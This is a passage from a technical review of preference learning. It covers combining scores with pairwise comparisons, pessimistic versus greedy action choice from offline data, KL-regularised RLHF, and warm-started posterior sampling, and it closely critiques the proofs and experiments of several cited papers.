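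Katoch and colleagues also model some shared errors directly, with terms for a judge's preference for one position, for longer answers and for models from its own provider, and for how severely each judge scores. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations scored by GPT-4, they estimate a bias of 0.163 towards longer answers (95 percent interval 0.058 to 0.268) and a bias of 0.411 towards models from the judge's own provider, for which they give no interval. The second estimate is doubtful. If GPT-4 is the only judge, the data cannot be used to tell favouritism towards its provider's models from those models being better, because raising their ability and lowering the bias by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. Katoch and colleagues also write that the correction moved the provider's models up, whereas removing favouritism should move them down.

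They also ran simulations with 30 models and six ways of scheduling comparisons. Their method usually recovered the true ranking from less data than simple win rates or average scores did. Those baselines neither combine the two sources nor correct for bias, so the simulations do not show how much of the gain came from combining the sources.

### Estimating the whole posterior

A MAP estimate is a single point, and many uses also require a measure of uncertainty. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use variational inference, which searches for a simple distribution that approximates the posterior. In its usual form, the learner chooses a distribution q to maximise

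average over q of ln P(data | θ) − KL(q, prior)

where KL measures how far q has moved from the prior. For the running example with shared tastes, the best normal q has a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.44. This is almost the same as the normal approximation around the MAP estimate, because the posterior is nearly symmetric. The two can differ more when the posterior is skewed, for example when raters are unanimous.

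Baur and colleagues use this method to train neural networks that predict a reward for each action in simulated control tasks. They give each kind of feedback its own likelihood: Bradley-Terry for comparisons, an ordinal model for ratings and a softmax over actions for expert demonstrations. They also model emergency stops by assuming that a supervisor is more likely to stop the system at each step as its mistakes accumulate, and recent mistakes can count for more. The same objective can include any other kind of feedback whose likelihood can be specified.

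They argue that this removes the need to weight the different kinds of feedback by hand. That is largely true of the likelihoods, but their training procedure still has adjustable weights on the KL term and on a term that keeps predicted rewards consistent with predicted long-term values. Batch sizes can also weight the data implicitly. If a learner averages the loss within equal-sized batches drawn from 100 ratings and 10,000 comparisons, then adds the results, each rating counts a hundred times as much as each comparison. Sampling in proportion to dataset size, or rescaling the terms, restores the weights that Bayes' rule requires.

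### Sources that measure different things

All these methods assume that both sources measure the same quality. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a case where this is questionable. It ranks 18 language models by combining right-or-wrong marks on benchmark questions with comparisons derived from a reward model's scores on open-ended questions. When the researchers replaced their own reward model with a less accurate public one, the joint fit's rankings stayed similar in coding and mathematics, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.99. On everyday questions, for which they had no right-or-wrong marks, the correlation was only 0.25.

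Although the joint fit was stable, with the public reward model it predicted the winner in only 59 percent of held-out coding comparisons, compared with 68 percent for a Bradley-Terry model fitted to comparisons from the same reward model. The joint fit was stable largely because the right-or-wrong marks dominated it. Its ranking was almost identical to the ranking from the marks alone, with a correlation of 0.98. If people's preferences on open-ended questions reflect qualities that the marks don't measure, a single ability for each model cannot represent both those qualities and correctness.

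### Converting scores into comparisons

Some learners avoid a joint likelihood by converting every score into a comparison. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with estimates of each action's total future reward. For pairs of actions, their algorithm labels the one with the higher estimate as the winner, then trains on these artificial comparisons as it does on human ones.

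This discards the size of the difference, so a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 10 produce the same label. Because the label always follows the estimates, a Bradley-Terry model that can reproduce their order has no finite MLE. Khorasani and colleagues want a good policy rather than accurate worths, and they report that training on these artificial comparisons matched or beat a standard reward-based algorithm on six simulated control tasks. The order of the options is often enough for choosing between certain outcomes, but the choice between a sure outcome worth 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10 also depends on the size of the gaps.

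Conversion can also make the learner overconfident. The user's four scores for A and four for B can form 16 pairs. Suppose A has the higher score in 10 of them, about the number expected if d = 0.5 and σ = 1. Adding these to the raters' ten comparisons gives 18 choices of A out of 26. With the same prior and shared tastes, the MAP estimate of d is 0.69, with an apparent standard deviation of 0.38, compared with 0.44 under the joint loss. The standard deviation is smaller even though the converted data contain less information than the scores, because the learner treats the 16 pairs as independent when they reuse the same eight noisy scores.

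Li and colleagues keep the size of the difference by using soft labels. They standardise the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then convert a gap of z between two answers into a target probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) for the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0.5 gives a target of 0.62, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. A Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 can recover z from such a label. But the number of pairs still determines how much weight the scores get, regardless of how noisy they are.

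Neither kind of label contains the overall level of the worths. Li and colleagues therefore add a term that treats pairs in which both answers scored badly as evidence that both models failed. When they removed this term, the model became much worse at identifying such pairs. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad pair above a randomly chosen other pair, fell from 0.903 to 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. The accuracy of predicted winners stayed near 78 percent, so that measure alone would not have revealed the loss.

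Converting comparisons into a score works better in the running example. The ten comparisons alone gave an estimate of 1.39 with a standard error of 0.79. If the learner treats this estimate as one more noisy measurement of d and combines it with the user's scores and the prior, it gets 0.70, close to the joint estimate of 0.74. This shortcut keeps both the size of the difference and its uncertainty, but it fails if the raters are unanimous, because the comparisons alone then give no finite estimate. The joint loss works unchanged in that case, and gives d = 1.14 when all 10 choices are A.

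## Choosing an action from a fixed set of comparisons

A learner usually estimates preferences to choose an action, such as which answer to give a user. The greedy choice is the action with the highest estimated worth. When the learner has only a fixed set of comparisons, the greedy choice can be bad even if the estimate fits those comparisons well. The comparisons provide information about θ only along the feature differences between options that raters compared, and an action's worth may depend on θ in other directions.

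### A greedy and a pessimistic choice

Suppose the two features are accuracy and brevity, and β = 1. Raters made about 500 comparisons between answers that differed by one unit of accuracy, but only four between answers that differed by one unit of brevity. This could give

θ̂ = (1, 0.5), M = diag(100, 1)

where M is the information matrix, with 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weight on accuracy has a standard error of 0.1 and the weight on brevity has a standard error of 1.

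The learner can give an accurate answer with features (1, 0) or a very brief one with features (0, 3). Their estimated worths are 1 and 1.5, so the greedy choice is the brief answer. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a width that reflects its uncertainty about each action:

pessimistic score of a = ⟨a, θ̂⟩ − c √(aᵀ M⁻¹ a)

| Action | Estimated worth | Width at c = 1 | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
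| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0, 3) | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |

Pessimism reverses the choice here for any multiplier c above about 0.17. An action's pessimistic score is the lowest worth it could have if the true θ lies within an ellipse around θ̂, and c sets the size of the ellipse. Under the normal approximation, the ellipse contains the true θ about 39 percent of the time at c = 1 and 95 percent of the time at c = 2.45.

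Pessimism is not obviously right in this example. With a flat prior, the brief answer still has a 57 percent chance of being better, so a learner that relies on its posterior and maximizes expected worth should choose it. But this choice depends heavily on the flat prior. A normal prior with variance 1 on each weight would shrink the estimate to about (0.99, 0.25), and the greedy choice would then also be the accurate answer.

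Pessimism helps more when there are many poorly studied actions. Suppose one action is known to be worth 2, while 100 others are worth 0 but have independent estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. The greedy learner picks the good action 10 percent of the time, because at least one of the others usually looks better by luck. With c = 2, the pessimistic learner picks it 99.7 percent of the time.

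### How greedy choice fails

The standard theoretical result for comparisons comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Let S = (1/n) Σ x xᵀ, where x is the feature difference in one of n comparisons. If there are N features and S is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ the MLE satisfies

√[(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ S (θ̂ − θ)] ≤ C √[(N + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n)]

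Here C is an unspecified constant and γ is a lower limit on p(1 − p). When S is not invertible, the bound needs a small extra term. The square of the left-hand side is the squared error of the estimated differences in worth, averaged over the comparisons in the file. A pair that raters compared only once therefore has almost no effect on this average.

Zhu and colleagues use four options to show what this can hide. The true weights are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature, which is zero for every option, only serves to make the weights sum to zero.)

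| Option | Features | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Raters compare options 2 and 3 once and options 1 and 2 in the other n − 1 comparisons. The estimate of the first weight therefore depends entirely on the single choice between options 2 and 3, where the rater picks the worse option with probability 0.27. When that happens, the estimated weight is positive and about as large as the limits on θ allow. The greedy learner then picks option 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 compared with option 4.

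The theorem states that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any n above 1, although the published proof covers only n above 500. The expected loss approaches 0.27 as n grows. Yet with 10,000 comparisons, an error of about 2.4 in the first weight adds only about 0.02 to the weighted error in the bound. Testing the model on more comparisons of options 1 and 2 would not reveal the problem either.

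A pessimistic learner avoids this mistake. The widths of options 1 and 2 stay large however many times the two are compared, because those widths depend on the first weight. The width of option 4 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Until it is small enough, the learner may choose option 3 instead of the better option 4, for a loss of only 0.1. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues found that the pessimistic learner's loss fell towards zero while the greedy learner's did not. The example is deliberately extreme, since the second pair never gets another comparison. If that pair received even a small fixed share of the comparisons, the greedy learner would eventually choose correctly too.

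### Coverage

The guarantee for pessimism follows from a short argument. If the true θ lies in the ellipse, no action's score exceeds its true worth. The learner picks the action with the highest score, so the true worth of its choice is at least the score of the best action, a*. That score is at most two widths below the true worth of a*, because the estimate may be one width too low and the learner then subtracts another. Therefore

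loss ≤ 2c √(a*ᵀ M⁻¹ a*)

Only the width of the best action appears in this bound. The data cover an action when its width is small. For the greedy choice, the same argument gives a bound equal to the sum of the widths of the best action and the chosen action, so the data must cover every action that might look attractive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this as the difference between single-policy and all-policy coverage, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the data do not cover the best action, a pessimistic learner can still do almost as well as the best covered action. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on pessimism's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor.

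Because comparisons determine only differences in worth, the width of an option on its own can be infinite. This happens if raters compare only options with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), which have the same first feature. But the learner only has to choose between these two options, and the first weight doesn't affect that choice. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector v from every option's features before calculating its score. With v = (1, 0), both widths are finite.

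The reference can change a pessimistic choice but not a greedy one. These are the scores in the accuracy-and-brevity example with c = 1.

| Reference | Score of (1, 0) | Score of (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.9 | −1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −2.5 |
| (0, 3) | −3.5 | 0 |

When the brief answer is the reference, the learner keeps it because the data do not show with enough confidence that the accurate answer is better. Pessimism therefore means keeping the reference unless the data clearly favour an alternative. Zhu and colleagues suggest using as the reference the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

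Numerical scores can cover directions that comparisons miss, because scores also depend on the level of the worths. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting such scores directly with fitting the differences between scores for answers to the same question. Taking differences removes any offset that affects all answers to a question equally, such as a tendency to give lower scores to answers to hard questions. But it can increase the variance if those answers have similar features. For linear models, neither method is always better.

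### Splitting rankings into pairs

Raters for InstructGPT ranked K answers at a time, and each ranking was then split into pairs. Zhu and colleagues compare this shortcut with fitting the full Plackett-Luce model. Both estimates converge to the true θ at a rate of 1/√n, where n is now the number of rankings, and both lead to good choices when combined with pessimism and adequate coverage. Their error bound for the full model has an extra factor of K², which they attribute to a loose proof. In large samples the full model is more precise. It also had smaller errors in their simulations with rankings of four and nine options, and its advantage was larger with nine.

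When all the options are equally good, we can calculate the loss from splitting exactly. The last column of this table shows how much the variance of the split estimate exceeds the variance that software reports if it treats the pairs as independent.

| Options ranked | Precision of splitting, relative to the full model | True variance ÷ reported variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 94% | 1.67 |
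| 9 | 88% | 3.33 |

Splitting rankings into pairs therefore loses little precision, but a learner that treats the pairs as independent underestimates the uncertainty in its estimates. With rankings of nine items, a pessimistic learner that did this would use confidence widths that were too narrow by a factor of about 1.8. Calculating the variance from whole rankings corrects this.

### Is pessimism practical?

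The guaranteed widths are often far too wide to use. If worths can differ by up to 4, the factor 1/γ in the error bound is about 57, while the large-sample factor for nearly even pairs is 2. (Zhu and colleagues' formula for pairs uses only half the possible range of differences, but their formula for split rankings uses the full range.) In practice, someone has to choose c, and if it is too large, the learner will reject real improvements.

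Large models make the widths harder to compute. The calculation is manageable even with thousands of features if they are fixed, but developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights. Zhu and colleagues say that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and they leave finding valid widths for slowly changing features as an open problem.

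Researchers have proposed several substitutes:

- *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes training several reward models and using their lowest score, or their average score minus a multiple of the variance. This works only if the models disagree where they are wrong, and models trained on the same comparisons may share the same mistakes.
- *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty with the same form as the width above, including a reference vector. Its matrix comes from the outputs of a model trained on example answers, so the penalty measures how unusual an answer is, which is only indirectly related to what raters compared.
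- *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that earlier methods may be too pessimistic about policies far from the data. It instead fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic, with the aim of making greedy optimisation safe.

A different reply is that developers rarely make a purely greedy choice anyway. They usually train a language model to maximise estimated worth minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model before this stage of training. The penalty is the KL divergence divided by a constant η, and the best policy is

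π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(η × worth of a)

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that with this objective the learner can use its plain estimate of worth without calculating any widths. Single-policy coverage is enough, and the number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε grows as 1/ε. In their simulations, this performed about as well as methods with explicit optimism or pessimism. The proof uses the fact that when worths lie between 0 and 1, the best policy cannot change any action's probability by more than a factor of exp(η).

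Suppose the reference policy gives the brief answer from the earlier example 1 percent of the time. Its estimated advantage is 0.5, so at η = 1 the new policy gives it 1.6 percent of the time, and a mistake about brevity does little harm. At η = 10, the new policy gives it 60 percent of the time. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites a bound for the greedy method that also grows quickly with η. The bound is proportional to η exp(η), which is 2.7 at η = 1 and about 220,000 at η = 10. Because this is an upper bound, it does not prove that the greedy method performs badly at high η.

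The result of Wu and colleagues is consistent with the four-option example because they measure loss against the best policy under the penalty. That policy may rarely choose the best action if the reference policy rarely does. The penalty also does not depend on what raters compared, so it discourages a well-tested improvement as strongly as an untested one.

### When a fixed file is enough

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning from numerical rewards. Without it, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies judgments of whole sequences of actions, including Bradley-Terry comparisons, under the same kind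 of coverage. It finds that learning may be statistically intractable when the judgment depends on the sequence in a complicated, nonlinear way.

Developers can't check single-policy coverage directly because they don't know the best policy. Collecting data from the model they are about to train helps, since the KL penalty keeps the new policy close to that model. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) shows that if the penalty is strong enough, such data are sufficient without a separate coverage assumption, and the number of samples needed grows polynomially in 1/ε. This result is for numerical rewards, so it does not automatically extend to comparisons.

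*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning from a fixed set can require many more comparisons than collecting new ones as the model is updated. Both requirements depend on a coverage number C, which is large when the features vary much less under the model that produced the answers than under the target policy. In the worst case, any method that uses only pairs from the original model needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² to reach an error of ε. A learner that keeps collecting comparisons from its updated model needs about C ln(1/ε), because each update improves the coverage of the next batch. At ε = 0.01, the factors multiplying C are 10,000 and 4.6. Both results assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the faster rate also requires sufficiently large batches. The lower bound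 applies to pairs drawn from the original model, so a better choice of pairs can avoid it.

More comparisons may also fail to help if the learner cannot observe everything that affects the judgments. In a conversation, for instance, an answer's worth may depend on a goal that the user never states, and the learner has to infer that goal from the user's messages. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that makes such inferences with an imperfect model and then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the inferred features. Their error bound has three parts:

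- A sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n.
- An error from the imperfect inferences.
- An error from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable.

With the recommended regularisation, the sum of the last two parts is proportional to the square root of the inference error, and more comparisons do not directly reduce it. Once n is roughly the inverse of the inference error, up to constants that can be very large, a better model of the user lowers the bound more than further comparisons do. The actual error may still keep falling with more comparisons, because this is only an upper bound.

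The constants also make the bound less informative for long conversations. If each turn can add or subtract up to one unit of worth, a ten-turn conversation multiplies the first two parts of the bound by about 485 million. The bound measures error along the feature differences in the data, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues, so even a small value would not guarantee a good choice of action without coverage.

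## Starting online learning from offline comparisons

A learner that can collect new scores can try actions that the offline comparisons don't cover, observe the user's scores and correct its estimates. Uncertainty about an action, which was a reason to avoid it when the data were fixed, is now also a reason to try it, because the learner can use what it finds out in every later round.

### Why a point estimate is not enough

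Suppose a user will ask for 100 answers. Answer A is known to be worth 1, and the learner's posterior for the value of answer B is normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner that acts on its MAP estimate gives A every time, so it gets no more data about B. But B is better with probability 0.31, so always giving A loses an average of about 0.20 per round, or 20 in total, compared with always giving the better answer. If σ = 1, trying B four times loses about 2 on average. Switching to B if its posterior mean is then above 1 gains an average of about 15 over the remaining 96 rounds.

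If the standard deviation for B were 0.1 instead, B would be better only about once in 3.5 million cases, and trying it would be pointless. The MAP estimates are the same in both situations, so the learner also needs the width of the posterior.

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, dates from 1933 and is a simple way to use that width. In each round, the learner draws one θ from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if that θ were true, and updates the posterior with the resulting score. The chance of taking an action therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best. In the example, the learner tries B in the first round with probability 0.31. As scores accumulate, the draws vary less and the learner settles on one action.

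The main alternative to posterior sampling is the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which adds the width to each estimate instead of subtracting it as the pessimistic method in the previous section does. Agnihotri and colleagues prefer sampling because it usually performs better and doesn't require the learner to construct confidence sets and optimise over them.

Researchers usually judge such methods by their regret, the total reward lost by not taking the best action from the start. Bayesian regret averages this loss over the prior, the data and the learner's random draws.

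### Three ways to approximate the draws

Scores alone give a normal posterior, which is easy to draw from, but the logistic terms for comparisons destroy this property. (Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the probability of the learner's own actions, but that probability cancels.)

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the MAP estimate, whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian there. In the running example, the ten comparisons and the prior give a MAP estimate of 0.90 for d, the worth of A minus the worth of B, with a standard deviation of 0.57. The learner draws from this normal distribution and can update it exactly with each new score, using the formulas for normal data, so the warm start requires only one logistic regression. The approximation is less accurate when the posterior is skewed. If the raters had chosen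 A all ten times, the approximate probability that B is better would be 0.6 percent, compared with 0.2 percent under the exact posterior.

An ensemble is a fixed collection of models, each fitted to a differently perturbed version of the data. In each round, the learner picks one model at random and acts on it. This suits neural networks, whose Hessians are too large to handle and which are too slow to refit from scratch every round. But a small ensemble can miss unlikely possibilities. After the ten comparisons, the exact posterior probability that B is better is about 5 percent. An ensemble of ten independent draws from this posterior has a 60 percent chance of containing no model that ranks B higher. The learner would then not try B until new scores changed the ranking in at least one model.

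The remaining method is to perturb the data afresh in every round and solve the MAP problem again. For scores with normal noise and a normal prior, this produces exact draws from the posterior. The learner adds noise ζ with variance σ² to each score and replaces the prior mean μ₀ with a random draw θ̃ from the prior. It then minimises

Σ (r + ζ − ⟨a, θ⟩)² / (2σ²) + ½ (θ − θ̃)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (θ − θ̃)

Setting the gradient to zero gives

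θ* = V [Σ a (r + ζ) / σ² + Σ₀⁻¹ θ̃], with V = [Σ a aᵀ / σ² + Σ₀⁻¹]⁻¹

Here V is the posterior covariance. Three facts show that θ* has the posterior distribution:

1. θ* is a weighted sum of normal variables plus a constant, so it is normal.
2. The noise ζ averages zero and θ̃ averages μ₀. Substituting these values gives the posterior mean.
3. The noise contributes Σ a aᵀ / σ² to the covariance of the bracket, and the prior draw contributes Σ₀⁻¹. These add up to V⁻¹, so the covariance of θ* is V V⁻¹ V = V.

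In the running example, with only the user's eight scores, the perturbed estimate of d is (2(0.5 + e) + z) / 3, where e has variance 1/2 and z has variance 1. Its mean is 0.33 and its standard deviation is 0.58, and both match the exact posterior. Without the perturbations, the learner would get 0.33 every time.

### How warmPref-PS works

Agnihotri and colleagues call their algorithm warmPref-PS, short for preference-warmed posterior sampling. It has four steps:

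1. Start with a normal prior on θ and multiply it by the likelihood of the stored comparisons. The result is the "informed prior".
2. Draw one θ from the current distribution.
3. Take the action with the highest worth under that draw, and observe the user's score.
4. Multiply the distribution by the likelihood of the score, and return to step 2.

Suppose the learner in the running example has the ten comparisons but no scores yet. Under the Laplace approximation, it gives B in the first round with probability 0.06. If it gives A and the user's score is −1, the probability of giving B next rises to about 0.10. A score of 2 instead lowers it to about 0.025. The changes are small because a score for A also depends on how generously the user scores overall, and the comparisons provide no information about that.

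The paper suggests that the choice of actions to include in the file is informative about θ, but its loss does not use this information.

For practical use, Agnihotri and colleagues replace the exact draw with a perturbed MAP estimate. Their bootstrapped version starts from the joint loss for the user's θ and the raters' ϑ, and changes it in each round as follows:

- It adds standard normal noise to every score.
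- It gives each comparison a random weight ω, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- It shifts the centre of the prior on θ, and the expected difference between θ and ϑ, by random draws.

The noise in the scores has the right variance only if σ = 1. The random shifts should have a mean of zero, but in the published formulas they have a mean of μ₀. The prior on θ is therefore centred on 2μ₀ instead of μ₀, which is wrong unless μ₀ is zero.

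The weights cause a larger problem because their mean is too low. Noise can't be added to a choice as it can to a score, so a random weight is a sensible substitute. To imitate the posterior in large samples, the weights should have a mean and a variance of 1. Weights of 0 or 1 have a mean of 0.5, so on average they halve the influence of the comparisons, while the scores and the prior keep their full weight. In the running example with shared tastes and all eight scores, halving the comparison term moves the estimate of d from 0.74 to 0.59.

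It also makes the learner explore more. The table gives the probability that the first draw favours B, after the ten comparisons and before any scores.

| Method | Probability that the draw favours B |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 4.9% |
| Laplace approximation | 5.8% |
| Perturbed MAP, weights of 0 or 2 | 5.5% |
| Perturbed MAP, weights of 0 or 1 | 12.0% |

With the published weights, the learner would try B more than twice as often as the posterior justifies. Doubling the weights nearly removes the error. The smaller published weights may happen to protect the learner when the raters and the user disagree, but λ is already meant to do that.

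### How many comparisons identify the best action?

Agnihotri and colleagues prove a theorem about when the comparisons alone are enough to identify the best action with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume that the raters share the user's tastes exactly (λ = ∞), that β is finite, and that both actions in each pair are independent draws from a distribution that gives every action a probability of at least μ_min. The sufficient number of comparisons for K actions is

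N > [ln K + (k − 1) ln ln K] / (μ_min² ε)

where k is the number of comparisons needed to settle the hardest pair.

If the raters never make mistakes, k = 1. With 10 actions drawn uniformly and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10² × ln 10 / 0.1, or about 2,300 comparisons, while the experiments use 20.

Most of this gap comes from the proof, which requires raters to compare all 45 pairs. This takes about 220 comparisons on average. The proof then uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a waiting time exceeds ten times its mean at 10 percent. But 300 comparisons are enough to cover every pair with 90 percent probability. Covering every pair is also unnecessary. If raters never make mistakes, an action that has lost once cannot be the best, so the learner only needs each of the other nine actions to lose at least once. About 120 comparisons achieve this with 90 percent probability.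 The features can reduce the number further, since each comparison also provides information about actions that were not in it.

Twenty comparisons are still too few for elimination to work reliably. They cover about 15 of the 45 pairs on average, and they leave a single unbeaten action less than one time in ten. The theorem therefore describes a case where almost nothing is left to learn online. The experiments instead test whether a small set of offline comparisons gives the learner a useful head start, so their results neither confirm the theorem nor follow from it.

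When raters do make mistakes, the formula can be too optimistic. For two actions that look equally good under the prior, the paper's sufficient number is

N > ln(1/ε − 1) / (βd)

With βd = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives three comparisons. But the better action wins a majority of three only 82 percent of the time, and reaching 90 percent takes seven comparisons. The proof considers a file in which every choice favours the better action. The error is much larger for close pairs. At βd = 0.1, the formula gives 22 comparisons, but about 660 are needed. The theorem for K actions uses the same calculation for each pair, although slack in its other steps may make up for the error.

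### The regret bound

The paper's other main theorem bounds the regret of warmPref-PS over T rounds. The proof makes a list of candidate actions, consisting of every action that won at least one comparison and every action that never appeared in the file. Let f₂ be a bound on the expected length of this list, and f₁ a bound on the probability that the best action is missing from it. Then

regret ≤ √(T f₂ [ln f₂ + f₁ ln(K/f₁)]) + 2√(2 ln K) × T f₁

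The first term is the loss from searching among the candidates, and the second is the loss from cases where the list omits the best action. The theorem allows for imperfect raters, whose β and λ enter through f₁ and f₂.

For the settings of the experiments (10 actions, 4 features, 100 rounds, 20 comparisons, β = 10 and λ = 100), the formula for f₂ reaches its maximum of 10, which means that the comparisons have ruled out no actions. The regret bound is then about 60. The same method gives a bound of 48 for a learner that ignores the comparisons and keeps all ten actions as candidates, so the theorem doesn't predict any benefit from the comparisons at these settings.

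Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that regret stays constant when the file is very large and comes from a near-optimal expert. This is plausible, because a large file from consistent raters with the user's tastes would leave little doubt about the best action, but the published argument doesn't establish it. As β grows, the formula for f₂ falls below 1, but the list doesn't become that short, because even if raters never make mistakes, an action enters the list as soon as it beats a worse one. With a large enough file, nine of the ten actions will be on the list. A proof would need a stricter rule for keeping an action as a candidate.

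### What the experiments found

Unless stated otherwise, the simulations use the settings above, and each result is an average over five runs. Agnihotri and colleagues compare the bootstrapped version of warmPref-PS with three alternatives. PS and LinTS are forms of posterior sampling that ignore the stored comparisons. The third is a hybrid version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The hybrid takes a random action 16 percent of the time and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated reward, updating its estimates as scores arrive.

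Regret fell as the raters became more consistent, as their tastes came closer to the user's, and as the number of offline comparisons grew. Even five comparisons from raters with β = 5 reduced regret by 25 to 50 percent. A separate test varied the number of features and the correlation between actions.

| Features | Correlation between actions | PS | LinTS | warmPref-PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 58.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
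| 2 | 0.8 | 61.4 | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 34.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 34.8 |

warmPref-PS has 39 to 42 percent less regret than LinTS. The reported spread is at most about 3 for any entry, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with few runs.

These results show that the comparisons help when the model is right, which is unsurprising because PS and LinTS receive less information. A simpler method that uses the same comparisons would be a more informative baseline. For example, a learner could fit a logistic regression to the comparisons, use its Laplace approximation as the prior, and then run ordinary posterior sampling. Agnihotri and colleagues considered converting the comparisons into artificial rewards for a baseline, but decided that this would be unfair. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from their method and how much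 from using the comparisons at all.

The raters are also unusually good. At λ = 100, each of their weights typically differs from the user's by only 0.01. The paper calls raters with β = 5 "mediocre", but if two answers differ in worth by 0.5, such raters choose the better one 92 percent of the time. The Mechanical Turk workers in the study by Shah and colleagues were right less often than that on four of the five tasks with correct answers.

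### Wrong and estimated values of β and λ

The algorithm needs values for β and λ, and Agnihotri and colleagues tested it with wrong values. They also tested it with raters who always choose the option they value more, while the algorithm still assumed a softmax with β = 10. In every test, regret stayed below that of the baselines, although it rose as the assumed β or λ moved further from its true value.

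The test with deterministic raters is mild, because raters with β = 10 already choose the better option almost every time unless the two are close. The test of λ omits the more dangerous mistake, which is assuming too high a λ when the raters' tastes differ from the user's. The true λ in the test was 1,000, so the raters' tastes were practically identical to the user's. In that case, assuming too low a λ only wastes some good evidence, and assuming too high a λ changes almost nothing.

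That mistake can greatly reduce the reward the learner earns. Suppose raters made 1,000 comparisons and chose A 80 percent of the time, but the user actually prefers B by 1. A learner that assumes shared tastes starts with an estimate of 1.38 for d and a standard deviation of 0.08. It will practically never try B, so it gets 1 less reward than it could in practically every round. Scores for A can't correct the estimate of d, because a low score for A only leads the learner to lower its estimates of both answers. With λ² = 2, the learner would start with an estimate of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.71. It would try B in the first round with probability 0.16 and would soon learn that the user prefers B.

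To handle an unknown β, Agnihotri and colleagues tested the two estimates described earlier, one by maximum likelihood and one from the entropy of the actions in the file. They set λ to 10,000 to isolate the effect of β. Performance was worse than with the true β but still better than posterior sampling without the file.

Small files contain little information about β. In the running example, the likelihood of the ten choices, averaged over the prior on d, is about four times as high at β = 1 as at β = 10, which is weak evidence for distinguishing two values that differ tenfold.

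A more basic problem with the entropy estimate, β = c/H, is that the entropy H doesn't depend on the rater's choices here. The pairs are random draws, and the rater only chooses between them. With ten actions drawn uniformly, H is close to ln 10, or 2.3, whatever the rater's β is. The estimate is close to 10 only if the analyst sets c to about 23, so the choice of c determines the estimate. The formula would make sense if an expert had picked the actions, since a consistent expert would pick the same few good ones repeatedly and H would be low. Calculating the entropy of the winners alone would make the estimate depend on the raters' choices.

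### When the file and the user disagree

*Leveraging (Biased) Information* (2024) shows theoretically why the learner needs some outside knowledge of how well the file matches the user. When offline and online numerical rewards come from different distributions, no learner can use the offline data to outperform ordinary UCB without a non-trivial limit on how much the distributions can differ. In warmPref-PS, λ supplies this kind of knowledge in probabilistic form, but the learner can't determine its value from the file alone.

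In *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that a strongly misleading prior can make the regret of posterior sampling grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They cite warmPref-PS among methods that typically don't account for a shift between offline and online data. That criticism is only partly fair, because λ allows for random differences in taste, though not for a shift in a consistent direction.

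Their own method, Anchor-TS, calculates three numbers for each action in every round and uses their median. The numbers are the average of the action's online scores, a draw from a posterior based only on those scores, and a draw from a posterior that also includes the offline data. Suppose the average is 0.3 and the online draw is 0.9. If misleading offline data pull the combined draw down to −2, the learner uses 0.3. If the combined draw is 0.5, it uses 0.5. The method needs a known limit on the shift for each action, which it uses to raise the combined draws so that the offline data can't make the best action look too poor to try.

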